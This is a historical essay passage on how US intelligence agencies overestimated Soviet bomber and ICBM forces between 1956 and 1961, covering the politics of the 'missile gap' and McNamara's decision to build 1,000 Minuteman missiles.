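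The NIE for that year had come out on 2 August, after three months of argument. The CIA's *Post-Mortem on NIE 11-4-56* (1956) lists the present and future strength of the Soviet heavy bomber force among the hardest points to settle. Yet the new photographs did not lower the forecast that followed. In the CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the Continental US in Mid-1960* (1957), a special estimate issued that January, the agencies put the number of Bisons in service the previous October at 40, the same figure they had given for the previous January, but they still expected 500 by mid-1960.

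The Army's intelligence chief dissented in a long footnote. He argued that the Soviet Union would have to add more than ten Bisons a month to get from 40 to 500, but the evidence pointed to two or three a month, a rate that had hardly changed for some time. He wanted to give a range of 180 to 500 instead, with the low figure assuming that production continued at the same rate and the high figure assuming that everything went as well as it could. Even 180 was nearly twice the number ever built. The State Department, the Navy and the Joint Staff joined the Army in asking for a milder caveat, that the Soviet Union might put less effort into bombers than the agencies had assumed.

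By May the senior board that oversaw the NIEs also doubted the bomber forecast. In the CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957), it put the Soviet force at 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears. The agencies had forecast about 90 and 130 for that summer. The board admitted that this called the figure of 800 heavy bombers for 1960 into question, but it decided to wait for the next annual estimate. It had some reason to wait, since there were inconclusive signs that Bison production was "at last increasing", and it expected much better evidence within months. It also thought the subject too contentious to reopen separately. The forecast therefore remained the official view for another six months.

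The agencies did not cut their big bomber projections until 1958, although Kaplan writes that the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, settled the quarrel in October 1957 and that the agencies then dropped the projections. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, by President Eisenhower's son, an Army officer on the White House staff, compares two successive NIEs. In November 1957, the agencies still expected 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers in 1960. The Air Force thought that those figures should cover bombers only, while the Army and the Joint Staff thought them too high. In 1958, the agencies lowered the forecast to 100 to 200 and concluded that the Soviet Union had probably given up on a rapid build-up.

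Kaplan is more persuasive about why Sputnik made it easier for the analysts to lower their bomber estimates. They could still believe that the Soviet Union wanted a large force to attack the United States, and suppose that it had switched from bombers to missiles. They now forecast 500 missiles, the same number they had forecast for bombers.

### The Air Force budget of 1956

Congress took up the question while the forecasts were still rising. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 280th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956) records that on 22 March 1956 Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, said his department was preparing for an investigation of the Air Force by Senator Stuart Symington, a Missouri Democrat who had been Secretary of the Air Force under Truman. Wilson then called for faster production of B-52s and new fighters. Otherwise, he said, the administration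 could not honestly tell the public that it was staying ahead of the Russians.

Two days before the meeting, Eisenhower had complained to Wilson that every military recommendation seemed to be for more strength, more money "or both". At the meeting, he said he had nearly fainted when the head of the Army suggested enlarging it to 28 divisions. Looking ahead to long-range missiles, he asked, "Must we forever keep on producing B-52's?" Even so, the administration soon raised planned B-52 production to a peak of 20 a month by early 1958.

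Symington's hearings opened on 16 April. The star witness, General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American nuclear bomber force, testified that within a few years the Soviet Union would have twice as many Bisons as the United States had B-52s. *Strategic U.S. Bombers* (The Press, 1956) reported that in June he asked for $3.8 billion a year for several years on top of the $5 billion already budgeted for his command. The chairman of the Senate subcommittee on defense spending said he would be willing to "give it all to them".

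In the Senate, Democrats wanted to add $1.16 billion for the Air Force to the $34.9 billion Eisenhower had requested for defense. The Press' *U.S. Air Force Budget* (1956) reports that the Republicans offered $500 million as a compromise, most of it for B-52s. Wilson called the Democratic increase "phony". He pointed out that the Bison had less range than the B-52, could not fly as high, and had no tankers to refuel it in flight, so it could reach relatively few American targets and still get home. This was a good point regardless of how many Bisons there were.

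By mid-July the Senate had voted nearly $1 billion more than the administration wanted, according to The Press' *U.S. Vote For Air Power* (1956), enough to buy about 120 B-52s at LeMay's price of $8 million each. The photo interpreters were still studying the first U-2 film, and only a few members of Congress knew the plane existed.

Symington's subcommittee heard 100 witnesses and published its findings early in 1957. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Symington Subcommittee's Airpower Findings* (1957) reprints them. The majority concluded that the Soviet Union had more jet heavy bombers than the United States and was building them faster, and that American officials had tended to ignore or underestimate Soviet progress. By then the Army was secretly telling the other agencies that Bisons were appearing at two or three a month.

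### What the forecast changed

Much of this pressure for money would have existed without the Bison. In January 1948, a presidential commission called for 120 more bombers than Truman thought advisable, according to Arms Control Wonk. Papers Past's *Comparisons of Air Power* shows Symington leading a Democratic campaign for more jet fighters in June 1955, after the May Day rehearsals but before the July air show. The Army's 28 divisions had nothing to do with Soviet bombers. For the 1958 budget year, the three services requested a combined $48 billion or so, while the administration was trying to hold defense spending to about $35 billion. The Air Force accounted for less than half of the request.

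Party politics also mattered. The subcommittee's three Democrats signed the majority report and its two Republicans did not. Saltonstall, one of the Republicans, called the majority "unduly pessimistic" in his *Dissenting View of Symington Airpower Report* (1957) and judged American forces superior to Soviet ones. He had sat through the same hearings, so the testimony alone can't explain what the Democrats concluded. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bombers and Aircraft Carriers* notes that the two Republicans also had the inquiry widened beyond bombers to cover naval aviation, which brought the Navy's rival claims into the argument.

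But election-year politics alone would not have produced this vote. The Press observed that Congress usually cuts large spending requests in an election year to show that it is careful with taxpayers' money. In 1956 it had been cutting foreign aid, but it made an exception for the Air Force. Even the Republicans, who were defending Eisenhower's budget, offered half a billion dollars more, though perhaps mainly to head off the larger sum. Wilson, who had no wish to help Symington, had argued for more B-52s in a private meeting because he was worried about Soviet production.

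The forecast had a modest effect on total spending. The Senate's increase was less than 3 percent of the defense budget and about a quarter of what LeMay wanted for a single year. Eisenhower's resistance probably affected the total more than the intelligence did. The forecast seems to have had a larger effect on what the extra money was for. In June 1955, Symington and his allies wanted fighters and tried to stop cuts to the Army and the Marines. A year later, after two seasons of Bison sightings, the Democrats wanted B-52s.

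## The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In the summer of 1957, while American intelligence agencies were still arguing about Soviet bombers, the Soviet Union tested a rocket that could reach the United States. The Soviet government announced the test on 26 August in TASS's *Announcement of Soviet ICBM Test* (1957). The agencies agreed in a special estimate of 18 September, the National Security Archive's *Evaluation of Evidence Concerning Soviet ICBM Flight Tests* (1957), that the Soviets had probably flown two intercontinental missiles, on 21 August and 7 September. On 4 October a rocket of the same type put Sputnik into orbit.

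The Soviet Union did lead in testing long-range rockets, but it never had the lead in missiles ready to fire that Americans came to fear as the "missile gap." By December 1957, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs as early as mid-1960, but it had only four in mid-1961.

The number of Soviet ICBMs mattered because American nuclear bombers were kept at a limited number of unprotected bases, and there was no defense against a missile in flight. According to Kaplan, analysts thought 100 ICBMs could destroy almost all of the bases. The United States planned to have only 24 Atlas missiles ready by 1960 and 65 by 1961. A Soviet Union with hundreds of missiles might have been able to destroy most of the American force in a surprise attack, or to win concessions by threatening to do so.

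### Where the 500 came from

Kaplan and the CIA disagree about when the forecast of 500 Soviet ICBMs first appeared. Citing a 1963 government memorandum, Kaplan dates it to the National Intelligence Estimate of 12 November 1957, which he says predicted the Soviets would have 500 by the end of 1962, or by the end of 1961 if they rushed. Howard Stoertz, who had worked on the estimates in the 1950s, reviewed the episode for the CIA in 1968. He dated the greatest overestimate to December 1957 and said its forecast was for mid-1960 to mid-1961.

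The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), a special estimate issued on 10 December, supports Stoertz's account. The agencies expected the first ten missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They thought the Soviets could have 100 about a year after that, and 500 "two or at most three years" after the first ten. A two-year interval puts the 500 missiles between mid-1960 and mid-1961, as Stoertz does, while a three-year interval moves the later date to mid-1962.

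Kaplan's dates may come from an earlier version of the same calculation. The CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957), a briefing of 11 December, reports that the agencies had just moved up their estimated date for the first ten missiles, which had been 1960 or 1961. Adding two years to the end of 1960 gives Kaplan's date, the end of 1962. The November estimate, the CIA's *Main Trends in Soviet Capabilities and Policies 1957-1962* (1957), has a section on such missiles. If it used the older starting date, both accounts are right, and the agencies moved up the predicted date of the danger by more than a year within four weeks.

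In December 1957 the agencies "arbitrarily defined" a substantial force as 500 missiles and estimated how soon the Soviet Union could have one, without claiming to know that it would build that many. The next full estimate, in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (August 1958), postponed the date for 500 missiles to 1961 or, at the latest, 1962. The agencies warned in a footnote that the figure measured Soviet capacity, not probable stockpiles. They also admitted that they had no direct evidence that the Soviet Union was preparing to produce or deploy ICBMs.

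Few readers probably kept this distinction in mind, and the agencies made it harder by also writing in December that the Soviet Union would seek a substantial force "as rapidly as possible". Since "substantial" meant 500 missiles, this came close to a forecast. George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist who soon became Eisenhower's science adviser, read the 1958 figure as one. *Memorandum From Briber to Killian* reports that he agreed with the estimate of 500 Soviet missiles in 1961–62 and thought the Soviet Union would have closer to 100 than ten by the end of 1959.

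According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence got its figure of 500 missiles by reusing its old forecast of 500 bombers. The match is suspicious, but missiles did not simply replace bombers in the estimates, because in November 1957 the agencies were still forecasting a large bomber force.

### Fewer tests than expected

By the summer of 1958 the CIA had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests, and then the tests stopped for a while. Thomas Lanphier, a former assistant to Senator Symington, refused to believe this. He now worked for Convair, which made the Atlas, and he had friends in Air Force intelligence. On 6 August he went with Symington to see Allen Dulles and told Dulles that his own staff were misleading him about the number of tests. An Air Force colonel investigated the charge for Dulles and found nothing to support it. Lanphier's friends had probably counted shorter-range missiles, which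 the Soviets fired from another range within view of the same American radar in Turkey.

Lanphier had an obvious commercial interest in Soviet missiles, but he had also noticed a real contradiction between the CIA's test count and the forecast of Soviet deployments. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready. The CIA had counted only six Soviet tests, yet the Soviet Union was forecast to deploy 100 missiles by 1959 or 1960. Lanphier concluded that the CIA had miscounted the tests, but it was also possible that the forecast was wrong.

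The agencies accepted this slowly. In August 1959 Dulles convened the Hyland panel, a group of outside missile experts and officers named after Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft. Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter describe its work in a CIA history that Bird and Bird reprint. When the panel had last met, in November 1958, the Soviets had carried out ten tests, and its members expected 20 to 30 more by the following July. They now learned that there had been only 15, and they concluded that the Soviet program was "deliberate" and not a crash effort, meaning one that takes priority over everything else.

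Even so, the panel thought the Soviets could have as many as 400 to 500 operational missiles by late 1962. The shortage of tests did not rule this out, because by Convair's standard 25 tests were enough to make the missile ready. The test count showed that Soviet leaders were not rushing, but it gave little idea of how many missiles they meant to deploy.

### The estimate of February 1960

In February 1960, Dulles's agencies approved NIE 11-8-59, in which they forecast for the first time how many missiles the Soviets would probably have on launchers, rather than how many they could build. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* contains the estimate's conclusions.

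American intelligence analysts had almost no evidence of Soviet missile deployment, so they reasoned partly from what the Soviet Union would need, as they had with bombers. They calculated that 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 would give the Soviet Union a very high assurance of severely damaging American bomber bases. Only a crash program could provide that many so soon, and there was "no indication" of one, so they forecast a smaller force. They assumed that one factory was making the missiles for the low end of their range, and two for the high end.

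The CIA later worked out how many launchers the Soviets had actually had:

| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The agencies' figure for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. By mid-1963 it was about four or five times too high, because the Soviets had begun to deploy missiles in some numbers. The error was largest for 1961, the year the agencies feared most. They thought it would be the Soviet Union's best opportunity because the United States would afterwards have growing numbers of missiles in protected sites that were much harder to destroy.

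The Air Force agreed with the other agencies about mid-1961 but disagreed about the years that followed. Its intelligence chief believed that Soviet leaders wanted superiority, not just deterrence, so he forecast that they would have 880 missiles on launchers by mid-1964. Counting launchers could not settle the disagreement, because it was about what the Soviets would do after 1961.

### Three forecasts and four budgets

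Six months later the agencies could not agree on a single forecast, so NIE 11-8-60, issued on 1 August 1960, charted three. Dulles favored the forecast of 400 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, the Air Force favored 700, and the Army and Navy favored 200. The State Department, the Joint Staff and the Defense Department's representative favored figures between Dulles's and the Air Force's. The estimate had 36 dissenting footnotes.

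Each of the armed services had chosen a figure that suited its budget. The more missiles the Soviets had, the more bombers and missiles the Air Force could request, both to hit those targets and to replace the American weapons they would destroy first. The Army and Navy were competing for the same money. The Navy also didn't need a large Soviet force to justify its own weapons, because it was about to introduce Polaris, a submarine-launched missile that an ICBM could not easily attack. The CIA bought no weapons, but according to Kaplan its analysts were eager to break into military estimating by proving the Air Force wrong.

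Budgets explain the ranking of the three forecasts better than they explain how high all three were. The Army and Navy had good reason to play down the threat, but even their forecast of 200 was more than twice the number of launchers the Soviets had in mid-1963. They expected about 50 by mid-1961, roughly 12 times the four that existed. This suggests that something besides self-interest was pushing all the estimates up.

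Kaplan reports that nearly everyone in the CIA and the Air Force dismissed the low figures, assuming that the Army and Navy were protecting their budgets. Naval intelligence also had a poor reputation, because its chief, Keith Brewer, had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb. These were reasons to examine the low forecast closely, but not to ignore it.

Accepting the Army and Navy's low forecast would also have required the intelligence agencies to reconsider Soviet aims, as well as Soviet missiles. Almost everyone in the agencies believed that the Soviet Union was trying to gain the ability to disarm the United States. The Air Force's figures implied that the Soviets could damage most of the American bomber bases by mid-1961, and the CIA's implied that they could do so by the end of that year. The Army and Navy's figures implied that they could devastate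 cities but could not disarm the United States.

Analysts outside government heard little of the disagreement. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending NIEs to contractors, including RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force. RAND's analysts then got their figures from the Air Force alone. They knew that intelligence could be wrong, so they checked whether their conclusions about the danger to the bomber bases would hold if the Soviets attacked with only 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500. They did not know that some agencies expected only 50. Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND strategist, brought the argument to a wider public in January 1959 with an article in *Foreign Affairs*. He wrote that what mattered was how much of the American force would survive an attack, not how many missiles each side had. The principle was sound, but the urgency of the problem still depended on how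 many missiles the attacker had.

### A rocket too cumbersome to deploy

The missile the Soviets had tested, which Americans called the SS-6, weighed about 500,000 pounds. It flew reliably and went on launching Soviet spacecraft for years, but it was hard to use as a weapon. Crews could not keep its very cold propellants in the missile for long, and it needed an enormous amount of equipment around it. The Soviets put it into service at only one operational location and waited for the SS-7, a smaller missile with storable propellants. Stoertz's review for the CIA concluded that they had made this choice some time in 1958.

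The agencies could have guessed some of this. In August 1958 they noted that a missile able to carry a warhead of 2,000 or 5,000 pounds over 5,500 nautical miles would cause serious practical problems, and that the heavier warhead would make them worse. They took this as a reason to think that the Soviets had chosen the lighter one. A year later, the Hyland panel and most of the agencies correctly put the warhead at 6,000 pounds. By the agencies' own earlier reasoning, a missile that size would be very hard to deploy widely, but they don't seem to have taken this into account in their forecast.

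Analysts relied on Soviet missile tests. Parkinson and Potter call the continued testing of the SS-6 the strongest evidence available, and it did point toward deployment, because a government seldom keeps testing a weapon it has decided not to use. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* from 1960 counts seven generally successful firings since early November 1959, two of them 6,500 nautical miles into the Pacific. But the Soviets also needed the rocket for space flight, which gave them another reason to test it. And some analysts mistook early preparations for the next missiles, the SS-7 and SS-8, for preparations to deploy the SS-6.

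Khrushchev encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production" of intercontinental missiles. A CIA paper that June accepted this as fact, even though it was co-written by Ed Proctor, the economist who had refuted the bomber forecast. At a conference recorded in the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library and Museum's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Timothy Naftali used Soviet records to explain the bluff. In late 1959, Khrushchev decided he was spending too much on the military. He put his money into missiles that would take years to develop, cut his other forces, and hid the weakness in the meantime because he feared the United States would exploit it. The historian John Prados added that the Soviets had a spy on the staff of the Joint Chiefs, William Whalen, with access to the National Intelligence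 Estimates. Khrushchev could therefore have known what the Americans believed about his missiles.

Khrushchev's claims about missiles were badly misleading, but analysts could not safely dismiss everything he said, because some of it was true, including the troop figure he announced in January 1960.

### The missing construction workers

The agencies had not found any missile bases, but they refused to treat this as a sign that there were none. They had some excuse, because the U-2 spy plane had flown over Russia only about two dozen times and had not yet reached Plesetsk, in the north, where analysts suspected a base. Analysts expected to find the missiles near railways, since only trains could move them, but the U-2 had covered only part of the network.

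A large missile force would leave other traces, though. Proctor and Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA branch that studied missiles, asked American contractors what it took to deploy ICBMs in the United States. Inlow then estimated that a Soviet force of 500 would require hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps as many as half a million, and many factories. The CIA had seen no sign of such an effort. Parkinson and Potter write that the agencies could explain away the lack of photographs but not the absence of this activity.

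By the formula from the first section, an analyst who is 80 percent sure of a large force should barely change his mind when a weak photographic search finds nothing. But if he thinks he would have a 90 percent chance of noticing half a million workers, seeing no sign of them should lower his confidence to 29 percent. The 90 percent is a guess, and it may be too high for a police state where foreigners could hardly travel. If the chance were 50 percent, he would still be 67 percent sure. The agencies could have studied earlier how visible such a project would be, and the answer mattered more to the forecast than another calculation of Soviet needs.

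In early 1960 the agencies finally went through the suspected sites one by one. The Air Force was reluctant to share its list, and the Air Force colonel who chaired the committee on missile intelligence had to demand it. By 4 April a working group had examined about 95 places. It confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam, and rated none of the others as probable, four as possible and 12 as undetermined. It doubted or rejected the rest. According to a participant's memoir, released by the Defense Department, an earlier review group had already told Dulles that its findings contradicted the February estimate.

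The Air Force concluded instead that the search was missing the missiles. General George Keegan, an intelligence officer at the bomber command, was among the officers who went further. He gave briefings with charts and photographs to argue that the Soviets were hiding ICBMs in barn silos and medieval monasteries. Such a theory is almost impossible to refute, because when one building turns out to be empty, the missiles could still be in another.

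The CIA adjusted its forecast in the right direction, but only slightly. Stoertz writes that the estimators meant to make "relatively gradual adjustments". Gradual change makes sense when new evidence arrives a little at a time, but if the original figure had no evidence behind it, small adjustments let it keep influencing estimates long after anyone can say why it was chosen. Kaplan reports that by the end of 1958 Dulles's staff thought the forecast must be wrong but did not know where they would find the data for a new one.

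### The British estimates

British analysts had much the same raw intelligence as the Americans but came closer to the truth about Soviet ICBMs. *Living in the Shadow* (O'Daly, 2016) shows that much of the evidence on Soviet long-range missiles came from American radars in Turkey and the Aleutian Islands, and that Britain had access to it. The British also ran radars on Cyprus and flew two U-2 missions over the Soviet Union. A shortage of evidence therefore can't fully explain the American error. The main difference was in what each side's analysts assumed about Soviet plans.

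The British were not better at estimating missiles in general, however. For most of the period they did poorly on Soviet medium- and intermediate-range missiles, the ones that threatened Britain. The Americans also badly underestimated how many launchers the Soviets would build for these weapons. Analysts in both countries were slow to change their assumptions, and the British relied on assumptions that worked well for one kind of missile but not for another.

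According to O'Daly, Harold Macmillan's government used British intelligence on Soviet missiles when it decided to cancel Blue Streak, a ballistic missile that Britain was developing, and the intelligence later turned out to be inaccurate. He considers this a rare case in which historians can trace a defense decision directly to an intelligence assessment.

### The gap in American politics

In August 1958, after his meetings with Dulles, Symington told Eisenhower that the intelligence agencies were misleading him. Eisenhower replied that Symington's informants could not know everything that the agencies' leaders knew. He was thinking of the U-2 and the radar in Turkey, which he was unwilling to reveal. He also had private doubts because he had asked an aide, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out why the Soviet bombers that had been forecast had not appeared, and Goodpaster had found that the forecast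 rested on false assumptions about production.

The Democrats thus heard the president play down the danger without giving his reasons. Most of them also knew only the Air Force's figures, since they took their lead from Symington. Senator John Kennedy used the issue in his 1958 re-election campaign and his 1960 presidential campaign. He said that the United States was losing the "satellite missile race" through "complacent miscalculations" and "penny-pinching budget cutbacks". The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* notes that when an estimate gives a range, politicians can stress whichever end suits them, but most of these critics did not know how wide the range was.

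The administration had helped to create the alarm. In 1959 Neil McElroy, the Secretary of Defense, testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no gap, because the agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. The new method was an improvement, but to the senators it looked as if the administration had adopted it to get a more favorable answer.

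On 29 January two Senate committees questioned Dulles. Lyndon Johnson, who chaired both, asked "why the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed". Dulles said repeatedly that the new figures reflected new evidence as well as a new method. He put the current Soviet force at "a few, say ten" missiles and presented the forecast that the agencies were about to approve. The committees' lawyer cross-examined him until 5:30 p.m. The committees suspected that the forecast was too low, but its figure for mid-1961 was at least 35 times the actual size of the Soviet force.

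Dulles came away angry and stepped up the search. That spring about 30 CIA analysts joined a task force under Proctor and Inlow. Eisenhower disliked U-2 flights, which brought Soviet protests and could spoil the chance of an arms agreement, and he had stopped them for 16 months at the height of the controversy. He allowed them again as pressure for evidence grew. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down Francis Gary Powers on a mission to photograph Tyuratam, Plesetsk and other suspected missile sites, the last U-2 flight over the Soviet Union.

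Parkinson and Potter think Powers would have brought back proof of the launch sites at Plesetsk and at Yur'ya, another suspected base, and perhaps evidence of a new type of missile. This evidence might have led the agencies to question the forecast before the August estimate. Instead, the agencies lost their best source, and Proctor reported in October that he could not yet foresee any breakthrough.

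Eisenhower probably could not have ended the argument by showing Congress the U-2's photographs. They covered too little of the Soviet Union to show that it had no missile bases, and his own intelligence agencies did not interpret them that way. On the eve of the 1960 election, the CIA's preferred forecast was still 400 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963. Kennedy exaggerated what the government knew and blamed Eisenhower for a missile gap that did not exist, but even in a full and honest briefing, the intelligence agencies would not have told him there was no gap.

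### Satellites and a spy

Eisenhower had already approved a replacement for the U-2 in February 1958. CORONA was a secret satellite that would photograph the Soviet Union and drop its film back to Earth in a capsule. The first 13 launches brought back no pictures. The 14th, in August 1960, carried 20 pounds of film and photographed more of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together. The pictures were much less sharp, but coverage mattered more than detail for searching such a large country. The next successful mission, in December, photographed Plesetsk.

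On 24 October 1960 a missile blew up on its pad at Tyuratam and killed Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces. Moscow Radio said that he had died in an air crash. CIA analysts noticed that an unusual number of aircraft flew to Tyuratam from the next day onward, and that testing then stopped for three months. Agents later reported an explosion with hundreds of dead and injured. From this evidence the analysts realized that the missile had not been an SS-6. Test flights in February and March 1961 confirmed that the Soviets had a new one, the SS-7. The agencies now had a possible explanation for the lack of missile sites in the countryside, which was that the Soviets had skipped deploying the SS-6 because a better missile was nearly ready.

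Colonel Oleg Penkovsky, an officer in Soviet military intelligence, gave the same explanation. He had approached the CIA and the British in August 1960 and first met their officers in April 1961. He told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev wanted the world to think he had a huge ICBM program when he had practically none. He also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles. His word alone could not settle the matter, since he might have been mistaken or a plant. But it led Inlow to recognize that, after three years of urgent searching, the evidence for a large force "really hadn't been much".

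The estimates fell in two steps, the first in June 1961, when the agencies lowered their figure for the current Soviet force to between 50 and 100 launchers. They wrote that they could not tell whether they had found so few sites because their coverage was poor and Soviet security was good, or because there were few to find. The Air Force estimated at least 120 launchers, while the Army and Navy correctly estimated "a few".

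In the summer of 1961, CORONA satellites photographed suspected missile sites across the Soviet Union, and most had no missiles or were at an early stage of construction. Early in September the Hyland panel met again and concluded that the Soviets had no more than 25 working launch pads. On 21 September the intelligence agencies issued a new estimate of 10 to 25 launchers and predicted that the force would not grow markedly in the coming months. Four days later Joseph Alsop, a newspaper columnist who had done much to spread the fear of a missile gap, published the gist of it. The estimate was still too high, since the Soviets had fewer than five launchers, but even 25 would have been too few to disarm the United States.

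The agencies took so long to correct their estimates because showing that there are no missile bases requires seeing nearly everywhere one might be, whereas one good photograph can show that a base exists. CORONA satellites could provide that coverage, unlike agents, radar and the U-2. Penkovsky's reporting and the Nedelin disaster made the absence of bases easier to believe because they gave a reason for it.

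The Air Force still dissented. It argued that the Soviets would deploy the SS-6 as a stopgap until the new missiles were ready, then build those faster and in larger numbers than the other agencies expected. The photographs could not refute this argument because it concerned future deployments. It followed from the Air Force's belief that Soviet leaders wanted superiority over the United States. If they did, a small force in 1961 had to be temporary. In June the Air Force had forecast 300 Soviet launchers for mid-1962 and 550 for mid-1963, but the actual numbers were 38 and 91.

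Kennedy had by then been president for eight months. In a conversation he secretly taped, his Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, called the missile gap a myth and blamed "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals in the Pentagon". Kennedy drew laughter when he counted himself among the people who had spread the myth, then asked for someone to study how it had come about. The John F. Kennedy Presidential Library and Museum played the recording at its conference.

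Satellites let the agencies count launchers while the Soviets were still building them. According to a National Intelligence Estimate published by the State Department, by October 1963 the agencies had found 18 ICBM complexes with about 220 launchers at various stages of construction, and they judged that 105 to 120 were ready for use. The CIA's later figure for that summer was 91.

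## American and Soviet forces after the missile gap, 1961 to 1985

By the end of 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos. The dates make it doubtful that the false estimates of a missile gap caused this buildup, although Kennedy had campaigned on the gap and then ordered a large part of the force. In the mid-1960s American officials began to make the opposite mistake, and the Soviet Union built far more missiles than they expected. In the 1970s critics of the intelligence agencies pressed for more alarming estimates, and several of those turned out to be too high.

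### Kennedy's first year

Eisenhower's administration had started the Minuteman and Polaris missile programs as well as the older Atlas and Titan. In the WGBH television interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense credited his predecessors with designing the missiles and beginning to deploy them. Kennedy mainly had to decide how many to buy.

McNamara proposed the first increases within weeks, in a budget review since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. He wanted to add $2 billion to the $41.8 billion in Eisenhower's last defense budget, with slightly more than half of the addition going to strategic forces and air defense. He sped up Polaris and asked for enough factory capacity to double Minuteman production if that later seemed necessary. On 28 March 1961 Kennedy reported changes in the planned ICBM force to Congress. According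 to *Missile Hearings* (1961), he dropped the last two Titan squadrons, postponed a mobile version of Minuteman, and added 150 Minutemen in silos.

In justifying the increases, McNamara wrote that deterrence depended on having forces that could survive an attack, and only "in a most indirect way" on comparisons of missile numbers. American bombers sat on about 60 unprotected bases, and only a third of the bombers were ready to take off within 15 minutes. This argument still relied on the intelligence estimates, because several hundred Soviet missiles could have destroyed the bases but the four that existed could not.

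McNamara recalled in the WGBH interview that he discovered within three or four weeks of taking office that the gap was in America's favor. He told a group of reporters this, thinking he was off the record, and the *Evening Star* put it in a headline that afternoon. He was comparing roughly 6,000 American warheads, most of them carried by bombers, with 300 Soviet ones. His memory of the intelligence is less reliable. He said the CIA had been right and the Air Force wrong, but in early 1961 the CIA also expected hundreds of Soviet missiles. The agencies did not cut their figures sharply until June and September.

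In September McNamara sent Kennedy his plans for the next several years in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*. He estimated that the Soviet Union had 25 to 50 operational ICBM launchers and described its buildup as "deliberately paced, not a crash program". He nevertheless recommended a force of 1,000 Minutemen by the middle of 1967, with 900 in silos and 100 mobile.

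The size of the Minuteman force was still undecided in December 1963, when the budget director Kermit Gordon compared forces of 950 to 1,400 missiles in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*. The administration then settled on 1,000 silo-based missiles, and the National Park Service's *Backbone of the US Nuclear Arsenal* reports that they were on alert in six areas by the end of 1967. The missile gap probably helped speed up the increases of early 1961, but it can't directly explain the final total, because officials chose it after they had stopped believing in the gap.

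### Why 1,000?

In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), given in San Francisco that September, McNamara conceded that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more accurately what the Soviet Union was planning to build. He meant the forecasts of future Soviet forces, since by the autumn of 1961 he had a fairly good idea of the existing ones. He also defended the principle behind the buildup, which was to assume "a worst plausible case" and be able to cope with it.

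McNamara said in later interviews that a new missile took five to seven years to design, order and deploy, so he had to plan for the Soviet force of the late 1960s. He couldn't know what Soviet leaders intended, so he estimated what they were capable of building. Carl Kaysen, on Kennedy's National Security Council staff, thought that about 400 Minutemen would be enough. McNamara suspected that Kaysen had planned for the most probable Soviet force, while he himself had planned for what he called the "most probable worst case". "Now, we were wrong," he said in an interview whose transcript is at the National Security Archive. The Soviet Union had built a smaller force than it could have, which left the United States with a larger one than it needed.

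McNamara's 1961 memorandum weakens this explanation. The Minuteman design already existed, and he told Kennedy that additional missiles would take about 26 months to produce once the factories had expanded to more than 60 a month. He was also confident that the United States would discover a much larger Soviet buildup in time to respond. If he was right on both points, he could have ordered a smaller force, kept the factories ready, and waited for satellites to show what the Soviet Union was doing. Uncertainty about 1967 was a better reason to buy production capacity than to buy all the missiles.

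A better explanation for much of the force is that McNamara wanted it to do more than destroy cities. After a Soviet attack, he planned to strike bomber bases and missile sites to limit the damage from any weapons the Soviet Union had left, while holding other forces in reserve to threaten its cities. Attacking the enemy's nuclear forces, a strategy called counterforce, requires many more missiles than attacking cities because the number of targets grows with the enemy's arsenal. McNamara's staff assumed that the Soviet Union might have between 400 and 1,100 hardened missile sites by 1967, although he said there was no evidence yet that it was hardening any.

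The Air Force and Navy proposals would have given the United States 3,569 long-range missiles by mid-1967, compared with 1,887 under McNamara's plan. McNamara calculated that the extra missiles would have added little to the threat against cities. In the middle case, either force would have destroyed 79 percent of the industrial floor space in large Soviet cities. The larger force would have destroyed 25 percent of hardened missile sites, compared with 7 percent for McNamara's. Even the larger force would have left most of the sites intact, and he judged that it was not worth another $10 billion over five years.

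Gordon's figures support the same conclusion. He estimated that under expected conditions the bombers, submarines and other missiles would kill 115 million Soviet citizens, half the population, without any Minutemen. Adding 1,000 Minutemen raised the number to 160 million, and another 400 raised it to 165 million. On pessimistic assumptions about how many American weapons would get through, the first 1,000 Minutemen made a larger proportional difference, raising deaths from 40 million to 68 million, but another 400 added only seven million.

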